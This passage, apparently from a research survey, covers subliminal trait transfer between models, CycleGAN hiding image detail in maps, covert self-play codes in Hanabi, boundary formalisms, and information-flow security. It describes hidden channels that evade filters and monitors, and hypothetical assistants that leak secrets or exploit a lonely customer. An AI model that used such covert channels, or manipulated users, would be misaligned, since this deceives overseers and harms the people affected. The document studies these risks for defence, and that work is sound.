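Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, note that the theorem covers only one step of training, whereas real training takes many. They tested longer training on a small network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. A student with the same starting weights saw only random noise and learned to reproduce the teacher's three extra outputs, but it then recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.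 When the researchers repeated the training but removed the part of each step that also improved digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

Chauhan and Shah varied the teacher's learning rate in a similar experiment. At a rate of 0.001, the student recognised about 50% of digits. At 0.01, the teacher moved farther from the shared weights and the student did no better than guessing, although the teacher still recognised 95%. The extra outputs still contained 1.79 bits of information about the digit, compared with 1.84 in a run where the transfer worked. The shared starting weights therefore act like the key of a watermark. The output contains the information in both cases, but this student can use it only if its weights are close enough to the teacher's.

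In most of the language-model experiments, the teacher has an extra instruction and unchanged weights, so the theorem does not apply directly. For this case, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that training on the lists gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists, nearly all of the effect disappeared. These vectors are specific to a model. Adding the corresponding vector to OLMo, another open model, made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

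Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, and not when they trained all of a model's weights. The effect also required an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, so developers who train differently may see less of it.

#### Filtering the lists

Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tested the defence of removing suspicious features by banning the most telling feature of a teacher's output and letting the teacher write again. A teacher instructed to love slugs wrote 8 as the second digit slightly more often than a neutral teacher. When the researchers banned that, it overused 3 as the third digit, and after another ban it overused 8 there. Such a replacement appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and output format, and in none of 24 runs with neutral instructions.

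The bans still partly protected the students. Under the widest ban, the outputs of a raven-loving teacher and a snail-loving teacher were still 81% as different as before, but the students picked up only a quarter as much of the preference. Changing the lists after the teacher has written them can also protect students. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. However, a teacher that writes the paraphrases can put a signal into them. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), traits passed to students through faithful paraphrases despite strict content filtering, although the effect was strong for only two of five traits.

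No reward favoured lists that revealed the instruction. The teacher's choice of numbers depended on the instruction because the same network handles animals and numbers, and the student then inherited the preference from the lists. The student's preference for pandas is the same in every conversation, so the experiment does not show its answers changing with a secret it receives.

### Photographs hidden in maps

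In an older experiment, two networks developed a code that people cannot see. CycleGAN, an image-translation system from 2017, trains one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn maps back into photographs. The first scores well if a separate network, trained to detect fakes, classifies its maps as real. Both score well if the reconstructed photograph matches the original. But a map does not show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so many photographs fit the same map.

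In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed plain grey at that spot, yet the network that turned maps back into photographs restored the dots exactly. When the researchers increased the map's contrast, they found faint, fine-grained variation in areas that had looked empty. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, ruined the restored photograph, as did ordinary JPEG compression.

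They also varied the hidden information directly. They edited a tree into a field at two places, recorded how each edit changed the map, and added both changes to the original map. From this altered map, the second network produced a photograph with both trees.

Any realistic map was acceptable, but the training objective rewarded maps from which the photograph could be recovered, so this is again the reward route. The causal evidence is less direct than in the chatbot experiment, because Chu and colleagues did not train a comparison system without the reconstruction objective. They did find that, as training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to produce a chosen photograph, which suggests that the second network was getting better at reading the code.

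CycleGAN's training did not require it to keep the photographs secret, but anyone who published its maps believing that they left out the trees would have published hidden information about them. The code is faint enough to be filtered out. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) added a filter that removes fine detail to a CycleGAN that produces images of cell nuclei, and the images became more useful for training another network.

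### Codes in a card game

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see their partners' cards but not their own. The team must play the cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, and scores one point for each card, up to 25. A player can spend one of a few tokens to point out all of a partner's cards that share a colour or a number. The rules require this hint to be true but let the player choose which one to give, and that choice depends on cards the partner cannot see. If two partners have agreed to point out a colour only when the card is ready to play, "green" also means "play it".

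Agents that train by self-play, with copies of themselves as partners, develop such codes without anyone programming them. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found the resulting policies extremely brittle with unfamiliar partners. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) showed why with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. The researchers trained ten pairs by self-play and then mixed the partners. About half of the combinations earned 10 points and the rest lost 10, because the lamp meant a cat in some training runs and a dog in others.

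#### How off-belief learning removes the code

Off-belief learning is a training method that Hu and colleagues designed to prevent arbitrary codes. It separates what an agent assumes about past moves from what it assumes about future ones. The agent interprets past moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had made them, and it expects everyone to follow the new policy from now on. If h stands for the agent's unseen cards and a for its partner's last move, then by Bayes' rule

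P(h | a) ∝ P(h) π₀(a | h)

Suppose π₀ picks moves at random without looking at the cards. Then π₀(a | h) is the same for every h and cancels, so the choice of move is no evidence about the cards. A move still gives the information that the rules attach to it, since a card that a partner points out as green is green no matter who gave the hint. The partner will infer nothing else from a move, so an agent gains nothing by using a code. In the game with the pet, agents trained in this way pay to remove the barrier and earn 5 points with every partner.

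Hu and colleagues prove that the method has only one possible result for a given π₀ and amount of randomness in the new policy, so separate training runs should agree. They also prove that if π₀ ignores private information, the result approaches the best policy that uses no conventions as the randomness goes to zero. Trainers can then repeat the procedure with the resulting policy, called level 1, in place of π₀. Level 2 interprets moves as coming from level 1, and so on.

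The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. SAD is an earlier self-play method whose agents had a different network design, so small differences between its scores and the others mean little.

| Training method | With itself | With separately trained agents | With an imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
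| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The drop from 23.97 to 2.52 is strong evidence that training produced the codes, since the rules and the reward were the same in every run. The reward makes it worthwhile to have some code, but which code develops depends on chance differences in training.

Off-belief learning does not make a policy secret-blind, however. A level 1 agent still looks at its partner's cards before it chooses a hint, but its partner draws no conclusions from the choice. Level 2 agents do draw conclusions and score over two points more, which suggests that level 1 moves reveal useful information to anyone who knows the policy. If the meeting assistant and the colleague were both trained this way, they would have no reason to develop a private code, but a colleague who had worked out the assistant's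 habits might still learn about the clinic.

The guarantee of a single result also depends on players taking turns. If two players must simultaneously choose the same one of two options, off-belief learning is no different from self-play and may settle on either option. Ordering the moves solves this, but the order can affect the resulting policy.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measure how much players rely on conventions without knowing what the conventions are. They calculate the exact probability that a play will fail from the hints and the visible cards. Players who use conventions succeed more often than this probability predicts, and the difference is the measure of their reliance. On the conventions that both humans and off-belief agents use, humans do no better than level 2.

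### Answers that vary with the user

Many studies change a detail about the user that should not matter and compare a model's answers. These studies can show that an answer depends on the user, but they rarely show why. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3, then leading models, all answered a test of common misconceptions less accurately when the biography described someone with little education. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers suspect that training on human ratings is partly responsible, but they did not compare models before and after such training. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) found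 that four models gave more complex explanations to students with a higher stated income, but it did not trace the cause either.

The way a study signals a user's identity can change its result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice, indicating the user's race through a name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. Changes in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and white users when race was signaled in the same way, but only 0.66 between users of the same race when it was signaled in different ways. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the difference between the two groups depended on the signal. A model that reacts to a dialect may therefore be reacting to the wording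 rather than to race, which is again the problem of proxies.

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) avoided several of these problems by registering hypotheses in advance and testing them once on new data. Language models rewrote 1,000 complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, which suggested writers of different ages, regions, education and social status. Three AI systems then decided what remedy each complaint deserved. Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-status styles won money slightly more often, but no gap was larger than half a percentage point. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases. In the one system that reported probabilities, consistent effects of the suggested writer explained an estimated 1.6% of the variation between versions. Most of the rest came from incidental wording and the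 order of the options. The systems therefore did favour some groups slightly, but arbitrary variation was the larger problem. Priest did not test whether training caused either.

*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of training. It follows ten families of open models through each stage of training after the base model. Chat models tend to answer everyone in standard English, so their replies alone are not enough to tell whether training treats all users alike. Kou and colleagues therefore measured which replies each stage made more likely, after adjusting for how likely the replies already were. In all ten families, training on pairs of better and worse replies favoured matching British or Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish, the English of Singapore. This finding concerns the style of the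 answers, not their correctness.

### Which routes the experiments show

The evidence is strongest for the reward route. Williams and colleagues' chatbot and the Hanabi agents demonstrate it, and CycleGAN very probably does. Kou and colleagues' result also fits if preferences between replies count as a kind of reward. In each case, training favoured outputs that depended on the hidden information.

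Subliminal learning demonstrates inheritance from a teacher's data. None of these experiments tested whether a reference policy's dependence on a secret survives reinforcement learning.

There is no clear evidence that trained policies come to depend on hidden information when doing so is rewarded no more than ignoring it. In Hanabi and in the game with the pet, chance decided which code the agents used, but agents that used no code scored less, so whether to depend on the hidden information was not an arbitrary choice. Shenfeld and colleagues' parity task had many equally rewarded answers, but they did not test whether the choice among them depended on a secret. A direct test would train the meeting assistant many times with a reward that depends only on whether the slot is free, then check each trained copy separately for a link between its offers and the clinic visits.

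## Respect for another's boundary as a specification

A developer who tried to forbid leaks one by one, starting with offers that reveal clinic visits, would never complete the list. Some AI safety researchers hope that a single requirement, that an AI system respect other people's boundaries, could cover most of it. To check a policy against this requirement, a developer needs an exact definition of a boundary. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch (2022) proposes one based on flows of information.

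### Critch's definition

Critch means boundaries in a broad sense that includes cell membranes, garden fences and national borders. He divides the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts. For a person, they are roughly:

- V, the inside, which Critch calls the viscera: her organs and thoughts
- A, the active boundary, which the inside mainly controls: her speech and movements
- P, the passive boundary, which the environment mainly controls: what she sees and hears
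- E, the environment: everything else

On this definition, a living system has a boundary that approximately separates its inside from its environment, and it makes decisions that maintain this separation. Influence should travel in a loop from the environment to a person's perceptions, then to her thoughts, then to her actions, and back to the environment. A virus that enters her lungs bypasses her perceptions, which is infiltration. A brain scanner that reads her thoughts bypasses her actions, which is exfiltration.

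Critch measures both with conditional mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits that Y adds, on average, about X for someone who already knows Z. With t for the present moment and t+1 for the next, the definitions are

Infil = Aggₜ I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfil = Aggₜ I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

The first formula measures how much knowing the environment helps someone predict a person's next thoughts and actions, if they already know her current thoughts, actions and perceptions. Any improvement means something has reached her without passing through her perceptions. The second measures exfiltration, which is how much knowing her thoughts helps someone predict what happens outside her, if they already know everything else.

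Agg combines the values for all moments into one number. Critch allows an average, a discounted average or a maximum. For example, if one bit escapes in only one week of the year, the weekly average is about 0.02 bits, but the maximum is one bit.

The definition also explains what it means for a person to decide for herself. Critch describes her by a decision rule that takes V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. Such a rule can describe her perfectly only if infiltration is zero, because the environment can affect the rule's output only through her perceptions.

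Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, advises researchers to "define boundaries in terms of information flow, not preferences", because different observers can often count the same bits but can only infer preferences from behaviour. He also writes that measures of information flow can express autonomy, privacy and freedom. Scott Garrabrant similarly writes in *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) that keeping information inside protects privacy, and keeping outside features from controlling the inside protects free will.

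### Rules about access and rules about influence

Most boundary rules for AI systems in use today concern access. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys how users limit which files, tools and networks an agent may use. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, lets users restrict its writing to the workspace or give it full access. Access rules such as "do not open the medical file" and "do not enter the house" are trace properties, so every refinement preserves them.

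Some access rules can only be checked against a long trace. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes several agents working in the same user's accounts, where one reads a value, another transforms it and a third puts it in an email. The third agent may not know where the value came from, so a monitor needs the earlier record as well as that agent's action to tell whether the action is safe. The rule is still a trace property if the trace covers all the agents.

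The rule "Do not let private facts shape what you tell others" is about influence, so a checker has to compare runs to test it. Whether the rule still holds after training depends on how it is worded.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) explains why access rules cannot replace this one. An agent may need confidential information to reason well, but then reveal it through a summary, a recommendation or a message in a negotiation. The paper proposes a component that inspects outgoing messages and can redact them, block them or refer them to a person. The component can catch a message that quotes the clinic's letter, but not an offer whose time reveals the visit.

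Tracking the origin of data has a similar limit. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) labels data and tracks the labels as an agent works. It characterises what this monitoring can enforce as safety combined with explicit secrecy. Explicit secrecy covers secrets copied into an output, but not secrets that only affect which output the agent chooses. This is enough to stop most practical prompt injections, in which hostile text tells an agent to send private data to an attacker, but it doesn't cover the meeting assistant, which copies nothing from the clinic entry into its offer.

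### An assistant entrusted with a secret

Critch's exfiltration looks like the right measure for the clinic visit, but the result depends on where one places the assistant.

If the assistant is part of the owner's environment, the owner released the information herself by an action, typing the appointment into her calendar. Whatever the assistant then does with the information happens within the environment, so exfiltration is zero.

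If the assistant belongs to her side and its offers count as her actions, exfiltration is also zero. The measure counts only information that gets out by some route other than actions, so it excludes the offer, even if the offer reveals the visit every time.

Her boundary has to run through the assistant. Suppose the calendar is inside the boundary, but the offers belong to the environment because she did not choose them. An offer that depends on the visit then carries information out without her doing anything. If visits occur independently in half of all weeks and nothing else reveals them, exfiltration per week equals the assistant's leakage. That leakage ranges from zero, if the assistant always offers 9:00, to one bit, if its offer always reveals the visit.

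A specification that permits either time therefore does not determine an exfiltration value by itself. Critch computes both quantities under a probability distribution over histories of the world, and the assistant's policy helps determine which histories are likely. A developer who assumes that the assistant chooses evenly at random will calculate an exfiltration of zero, but training may produce the assistant that reveals one bit a week.

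### An AI system that acts on what it infers

An AI system can also use private facts that nobody entrusted to it. Suppose a customer of an online shop writes to its AI sales assistant late at night, apologises often and keeps returning to the same product. The assistant infers that she is lonely and anxious. It tells her that other customers like her felt much better after buying the product, and she buys it.

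Exfiltration is zero because her typing is an action, and someone who knows her actions and the rest of the environment learns nothing more about the assistant's next state from her thoughts. Infiltration is also zero. The sales message reaches her as text on a screen, so knowing what the assistant had inferred doesn't help predict her decision once her perceptions and thoughts are known. The therapy chatbot that learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gullible users would also score zero on both measures, because everything it learned and said passed through text.

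The formulas describe the customer's side of the exchange. They test whether information went through the proper channels, but not how the assistant chose what to send through them. In the case of the entrusted secret, the harm is that a third person learns something, whereas the shop can use the customer's loneliness to harm her without telling anyone about it.

### Testing the definition on hard cases

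Commenters on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024) asked about seven awkward cases. The AI safety researcher davidad answered using a related definition, in which an action violates a person's boundary if it reduces the predictive accuracy of a simplified model of the person that includes their normal channels of perception and action.

| Action | Does it violate the boundary? |
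|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not |
| Destroying all her sources of food | Almost surely not |
| Withholding a cure while she is dying | Definitely not |
| Enclosing her house in concrete while she is inside | Probably |
| Giving her food that she would have bought anyway | Probably not |
| Offering a bad trade that she will accept because of an advertisement | Definitely not |
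| Showing her the advertisement | Maybe |

The concrete counts as a boundary violation because an ordinary model of a person includes the ability to walk out into the street. Destroying her food does not count, so davidad would add a few positive goals, such as supplying clean water and food. He considers the last case a weak point of the concept and thinks that protection from psychological harm and extreme persuasion needs further criteria.

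The verdict on the bad trade is more troubling for trained systems. In davidad's view, exploiting a tendency the person already has does not violate her boundary, provided nobody corrupted it. But training on sales or ratings rewards a system for finding such tendencies. The shop's assistant did not create the customer's loneliness, so by this standard it could exploit that loneliness without violating her boundary.

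Inference from ordinary behaviour is just as hard to cover. A neighbour who sees a woman's hand tremble may guess that she has Parkinson's disease. The tremble is involuntary, but the inside of her body mainly controls it, so it belongs to the active boundary and exfiltration is zero. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a short explanation of Critch's idea, describes a broader wish for privacy, in which people who do not want others to predict them well will take evasive action. Critch's formula does not count such predictions when they rest on visible behaviour, so it protects less than many people mean by privacy.

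### Crossings that the other party allows

Critch distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it, because surgeons, dinner guests and sexual partners all cross boundaries, usually without doing anything wrong. In his example, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. The exchange respects Bailey's boundary if Alex opens up in a way that lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too.

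Viruses are a harder case because, as a commenter on the 2024 post pointed out, cells let some of them in instead of having their membranes pierced. The commenter asked how this differs from taking in nutrients if the explanation can't refer to preferences. Critch's definition suggests that the difference is in what happens after the cell's decision rule admits them, since the virus stops that rule from working, whereas nutrients help to keep it going.

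This answer doesn't help the customer. She bought the product by her own decision rule, even if the seller got her consent by exploiting a weakness, and she goes on making decisions by the same rule afterward. A comment on *Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* (2024) points out that a membrane is a filter that its owner configures, and that manipulation can lead the owner to configure it to admit harmful things.

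### What a rule against exploiting weaknesses needs

The missing requirement is about how the AI system chooses its message. The strictest rule would make that choice secret-blind, so that it could not depend on the customer's weakness. The rule would also have to cover proxies for the weakness. Otherwise, a system barred from responding to loneliness could respond to late-night typing instead.

This rule would prevent a good deal of useful help if it applied to every message. A doctor should speak more gently to a frightened patient, and a teacher should notice when a pupil is lost. A more workable rule would separate what the system recommends from how it explains the recommendation. The customer's loneliness could make the explanation slower or kinder, but could not change which product the system recommends or whether it urges her to buy. However, a kinder tone can also persuade her to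 buy, so the developer would have to decide which features of the wording may depend on her loneliness.

To draw this line, Critch proposes in *Part 3b* that an AI system should have a scope as well as a goal, as an electrician does. The electrician may affect a home through repairs the owner has agreed to, but may not sneak in to unplug a heater, even if this would prevent an electrical fault, or use a broken thermostat to send emails from the owner's account. For Critch, a scope limits the process as well as the outcome, and can limit what a worker is supposed to think about. For example, a sales assistant's scope could include thinking about a customer's budget but not about her loneliness.

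He warns against combining the goal and the scope into one objective function. If violating the scope only reduces the system's reward, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the loss.

Davidad suggests two other additions. The first is to stop autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all, by having weaker AI supervisors reject any action they can interpret as a meaningful message. This would block targeted persuasion, but also nearly everything people now use assistants for. The second is a criterion for deception, which requires a model of what the person believes. This criterion would miss the shop's assistant if other customers really had felt better, because a true statement can also exploit a weakness.

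### Whether the formulas measure influence

Conditional mutual information can be zero even when one thing strongly controls another. Suppose a device stimulates a person's brain directly with one of two equally likely signals, and a lamp in front of her always shows which signal it is sending. Anyone who knows what she sees also knows the signal, so the environment adds no information and infiltration is zero, even though the device controls her thoughts.

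Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, describe the general form of this failure. If one cause is a copy of another, conditioning on one hides the other's effect. They propose measuring influence by intervention instead. The analyst cuts the connection from cause to effect, feeds the effect an independent random signal and measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. For the device, this measure gives one bit.

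The opposite error is also possible. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) gives an example in which the next value of a bit is 1 if two earlier bits differ and 0 if they match. Neither earlier bit predicts the next value alone, but together they determine it. A conditional measure attributes the whole bit to whichever source is being measured, so if one earlier bit belongs to the environment and the other to the inside, infiltration is one bit. This error is harmless for a rule that forbids all infiltration, since the environment does affect the inside, but it matters for a rule that allows a certain number of bits. James and colleagues suspect that measures based on interventions have the same fault.

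Another difficulty is that both quantities depend on which histories occur. Under a distribution in which nobody attacks, a flimsy fence and a strong one have the same infiltration. A person alone in a quiet room has little infiltration almost wherever one draws her boundary, because hardly anything happens around her. The analyst can use interventions to ask what would happen if someone did attack, but must then decide which attacks are realistic enough to include.

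Janzing and colleagues distinguish mutual information, which measures actual influence, from channel capacity, which measures potential influence. Like McIver and Morgan's measure of leakage, capacity does not depend on how often the owner visits the clinic, but it does depend on the assistant's policy. A developer therefore has to apply even a perfect causal measure to the policy that training produced.

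### Boundaries that move

A Markov blanket is the set of variables that separates V from E. Once its values are known, the inside and the outside give no further information about each other. *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* (Abram Demski, 2023) presents an objection by Sam Eisenstat. If the variables describe small regions of space and time, a blanket is a fixed set of regions. A dog may run left or right depending on what it hears, so no fixed set of regions contains the whole dog and nothing else.

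Demski later withdrew the argument, after John Wentworth replied that the variables need not describe fixed places. "The temperature of the dog's skin" is a good variable wherever the dog goes. Demski still doubted whether variables defined this way would have clear causes and effects, which Critch needs in order to tell perceptions from actions.

Living things also replace their parts. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, argues that organisms continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so they have no stable Markov blanket. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, answer such criticism with an algorithm that labels each small component as inside, boundary or environment and lets the labels change over time. It correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse and a simulated cell. These systems are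 simple, but the results show that a blanket can follow something that moves or exchanges matter with its surroundings.

Researchers also disagree about whether a blanket is a real edge in the world, which is a separate question. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) that some researchers have mistaken a tool for statistical inference for the physical boundary of an agent. Beck and Ramstead themselves write that a blanket indicates only one possible way of dividing a system in two, which is the more serious problem for a specification. The meeting assistant's exfiltration changed from zero to one bit when the line moved, and the mathematics did not determine where to draw it. Critch's observers must agree on the parts before they can agree on the number of bits.

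### Help that requires a crossing

A strict ban on crossing boundaries would also forbid some of the most valuable help. According to an account of davidad's plans cited in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), the plans would probably not stop people from dying of cancer. Cancer grows inside the person's boundary, so treating it conflicts with preserving the boundary. The plans could still prevent deaths from violence or pandemics. Davidad's proposal uses boundaries as a minimum standard of safety, not a complete account of what is good for people.

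A commenter on the compilation objected that even the minimum standard fails, because an AI system could run the whole economy until people had forgotten how to, then stop and let them starve without crossing anyone's boundary. The compilation's author replied that breaking a promise of support would be a kind of theft, and that a surgeon whose patient has consented does nothing wrong, though consent does not always excuse a violation. These replies seem right, but promises and valid consent are not quantities of information, so the specification has to define them separately.

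### Which boundary rules survive training

The table shows whether the protection holds no matter how training settles the choices the rule leaves open, assuming the trained policy obeys the rule as written.

| Rule | What a checker compares | Does the protection hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not open the medical file | Nothing; one run is enough | Yes |
| Do not cross without recorded consent | Nothing; one run is enough | Yes for the record, no for the quality of the consent |
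| Make the same offer in any two runs that look alike to the colleague | Pairs of runs | Yes |
| Offer only times that the specification also permits without a visit | The offer and the specification | No |
| Recommend each product with the same probability whatever the customer's weaknesses | Probabilities for different weaknesses | Yes for the recommendation, no for the wording |
| Keep exfiltration at zero, assuming that open choices are random | The assumed policy | No |

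Refinement can preserve a rule but defeat its purpose, as the consent rule shows. "Do not cross without a yes" is a trace property, so no permitted policy breaks it. But the specification leaves open how the system asks, and training that rewards completed sales or procedures will favour whichever way of asking gets the most agreement. For people with a particular weakness, that may be a request that exploits it. To make consent meaningful, a developer has to restrict how the request may depend on what the system knows about the person.

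The exfiltration rule fails because the developer measured the wrong policy. The same limit would protect the secret if it applied to the finished assistant, with the boundary placed between the calendar and the offers. In a passage that the compilation quotes, davidad proposes using boundaries as a safety property to check policies against. This check correctly applies to the policy itself, but the developer has to repeat it whenever further training changes the policy.

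## Specifications that stay secure whichever permitted behaviour is chosen

If a specification excluded every leaking policy, a developer would only have to confirm after each round of training that the policy still obeys the specification, without measuring leakage again. Computer scientists have found five ways to provide such a guarantee, or come close, for ordinary programs. Some narrow what the specification permits, others restrict how a developer may settle its open choices, and one withholds the secret from whatever makes the choice.

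### One public output for each public input

Roscoe requires that what the observer is allowed to know determine everything he sees. Zdancewic and Myers (2003), in *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security*, apply this requirement to programs whose parts run in parallel. Suppose the colleague names an earliest time in his request, and clinic visits never affect which slots are free. An assistant that offers the first free slot from that time onward meets the requirement, but one that tosses a coin to choose between 9:00 and 10:00 does not, even if the coin has no connection with the clinic.

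The strict rule forbids even harmless-looking randomness because a secret may influence it from outside the program. In one of Zdancewic and Myers's examples, two threads write "true" and "false" to the same public variable, and the result depends on which thread writes last. The program doesn't use any secret, but its code may share part of the processor's cache with data that another program reads only when some secret has a certain value. That read then affects which thread writes last, so the result reveals the secret. Meyers defends the strict rule by citing Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that read secrets through side effects inside processors.

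Every refinement preserves observational determinism. This property also makes probabilities easier to handle, because an output that never varies has no frequencies that could reveal a secret. *Probabilistic Noninterference Based on Program Dependence Graphs* (Giffhorn and Snelting, 2012) uses it to check parallel programs for probabilistic leaks.

Zdancewic and Myers make the requirement less restrictive by allowing threads to run in random order wherever the order cannot affect a public result. If two threads access the same memory location and at least one of them writes to it, the program must fix their order. Threads that write to different locations may run in any order. This protects against an observer who looks at each location separately, but one who could see which location changed first would still learn the scheduler's choice. They also accept programs whose total running time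 depends on a secret, since only someone outside the system with a clock would notice. The colleague waiting for the assistant's reply could time it in this way, so this exception would have to be dropped.

To meet the requirement, a trainer would have to make the reply identical for all calendars that differ only in the secret. Setting a language model's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick the most probable token, is not enough. The model then gives one reply to each complete input, as the leaking assistant does, but the complete input includes the calendar, so the reply can still depend on the secret.

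### Security under every way of settling the choices

Roscoe's rule rejects an assistant that tosses its coin before it opens the calendar, although the toss cannot reveal anything. Lowe wanted to accept this assistant and still reject one whose choice could depend on the calendar. The two assistants have the same four traces and are identical in the standard models of his field, so he had to record more than traces.

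In his model, each option in an open choice carries a marker. If a choice recurs during a run, its options keep the same markers. A "demon" settles all the choices by ranking the markers and taking the highest-ranked option available. A system is secure if, under every ranking, no action by the secret user changes what the observer can do or see afterward.

Suppose the assistant opens the calendar and then chooses a time. Its choice in weeks with a visit has a different marker from its choice in weeks without one. Some ranking puts 10:00 first when there is a visit and 9:00 first when there is none, so the assistant is insecure. If it chooses before opening the calendar, it faces the same choice every week. A ranking can then produce "always 9:00" or "always 10:00", and neither reveals whether there is a visit.

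Lowe proves that his definition accepts every system that Roscoe's accepts, and some others. He also proves that if two systems are secure, a system that begins by picking one of them is secure. Heck and colleagues proved that shields lack this property. However, Lowe's approach requires a more detailed specification, which has to state when the system makes each choice as well as what it may choose.

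O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, reach a different verdict on the assistant that opens the calendar first. Their comparable example is a program that reads a secret input from one user and then outputs either 0 or 1 to an observer. Two lists of zeros and ones, fixed before the program starts, determine its choices. It uses a public list for choices whose effects the observer may see and a private list for the others. The program is secure if, for any pair of lists, the observer sees the same outputs whatever the first user does. The assistant meets this condition if it uses the public list to choose its offer, because the offer then depends on the list and not on whether there is a visit.

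They need two lists because a system can leak secrets through the number of choices it makes. Suppose there is only one list, beginning 1, 0, where 0 stands for 9:00 and 1 for 10:00. In weeks with a visit, the assistant first makes a private choice, such as where to file a reminder. That choice uses up the 1, so the assistant offers 9:00. In other weeks, it makes no private choice first, so it uses the 1 and offers 10:00. A colleague who knows the list can infer the visit from the time offered.

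Language models can have the same fault. A model that draws all its tokens from one stream of pseudo-random numbers may write a longer private chain of reasoning in clinic weeks, which changes the numbers left for its public reply. Anyone who could predict the stream might detect the change. O'Neill and colleagues recommend separate streams for private and public choices.

Their lists cannot represent a choice that depends on a value the program reads while running, a limit they leave to future work. A trained policy makes exactly this kind of choice, because it can see the calendar when it chooses, so Lowe's verdict is the safer one here. The more generous verdict would apply only if the trainer made the offer depend on nothing but the colleague's request and a random number unrelated to the secret. O'Neill and colleagues also give a probabilistic version of their definition, which requires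 equal probabilities for whatever the observer sees.

### Refinement steps that preserve secrecy

A developer can also keep a permissive specification and restrict how she refines it. Mantel gives two operations for removing behaviour while keeping the secret safe. Suppose the developer wants to remove 10:00 from weeks without a visit. Every 10:00 offer would then be evidence of a visit. One operation removes 10:00 from weeks with a visit too, so that the colleague can't tell the two kinds of week apart. The other makes no change and leaves 10:00 in both.

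Mantel proves that each operation is optimal for a single step. One removes no more behaviour than secrecy requires, and the other carries out as much of the developer's request as secrecy allows. Before using either, the developer has to prove the specification secure by giving a relation that links states the observer must not be able to distinguish. The optimality result requires the smallest relation that proves this, and after one step the old relation may no longer be the smallest. When there are several observers, a version of the operations handles them all in the same step, so that a repair for one cannot undo the protection against another.

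#### Revealing no more than the specification

Mantel's approach requires a specification that fully protects the secret. Alur, Černý and Zdancewic, in *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, require only that the implementation reveal no more than the specification does. The developer lists the facts she wants to protect. For every run of the implementation, the specification must have a run that looks the same to the observer and lets him infer at least as much about each of those facts. If the specification already lets the colleague infer a visit from a 10:00 offer, the assistant may let him infer it too.

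They also criticise an approach by Jan Jürjens, which counts a secret as leaked only if the program outputs it. Ordinary refinement preserves this weaker secrecy, but the leaking assistant also satisfies it, since it never outputs the clinic entry.

Alur and colleagues prove a refinement safe by checking that the specification permits all of the implementation's visible behaviour, and that the implementation can match every step of the specification. Existing verification tools can do both checks. Together, the checks require the implementation to keep all the visible behaviour of the specification, so the method is sound but cannot certify some safe refinements. The simplest safe assistant, "always 9:00", meets their definition of a safe refinement but fails the second check because it cannot match an offer of 10:00.

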